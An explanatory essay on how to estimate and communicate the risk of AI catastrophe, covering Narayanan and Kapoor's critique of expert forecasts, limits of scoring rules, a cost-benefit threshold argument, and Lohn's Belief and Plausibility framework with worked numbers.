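One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin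 agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whose judgement to trust, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated tail risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and this hardly affects their scores. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate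 forecaster would score better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Someone could therefore exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using these particular probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or negligible. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to forecasting nearer events, such as the effects of AI on jobs, where forecasters can build up a relevant record.

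One reader replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself an uncertain judgement about an unprecedented event. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a defensible principle about freedom but not evidence that the risk is low.

Another reader pointed out that a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much a policy would help. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that a mission would deflect it. The chance of disaster would be almost zero, but cancelling the mission would be a terrible idea. A sceptic's 0.1% for AI may similarly assume that governments and companies will work hard on safety. If so, anyone who cites it as a reason to skip that work has misunderstood it.

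Defenders of forecasting answer that people who make decisions rely on probabilities whether or not they write them down. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for models, as a way to weigh considerations openly instead of "implicitly and all in our head". Suppose a law would cost $10 billion and would cut by a tenth the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The law is worth its cost if

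0.1 × probability × $10 trillion > $10 billion,

which means that the probability has to be above 1%. A legislator who rejects the law purely because of its cost is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

This answer is convincing for choices where the size of the risk matters. It doesn't show that anyone's estimate is accurate, and a policy that is worthwhile even at zero risk needs no estimate. But it lets legislators ask an easier question, whether the risk is above or below 1%, instead of choosing between 0.12% and 20%. Here, though, those two forecasts would still lead to opposite votes.

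*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting the strength of the evidence as well as the probability. For example, suppose a die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three hidden sides. Only one side definitely has a star, so your "Belief" that a star will come up is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

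For AI risk, Lohn would divide an expert's view into certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't be, and ignorance, with the three adding up to 100%. Belief is the first of these numbers, and Plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the second from 100%. The probability is the first divided by the sum of the first two. Lohn uses invented numbers to show that the two sides of the 2023 project could agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe:

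| | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

In this example, the 250-fold disagreement is entirely about how strong the case *against* catastrophe is. A page that collected only a probability would hide that. Nobody asked the real participants these questions, though, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. An interactive model could record both judgments by giving each premise two sliders, one for the evidence supporting it and one for the evidence against it.

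The method has its own problems. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results and that these numbers are still attempts to quantify something unknowable. People also have less practice estimating these numbers than estimating probabilities.

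Belief and Plausibility don't remove the need to make a decision either. The law in the earlier example is worth passing if the risk is above 1%. In Lohn's table, the worried group's Belief is far below 1% and its Plausibility is far above it. A legislator who accepted both numbers would still have to decide how much of the ignorance to treat as danger, which means choosing a probability.
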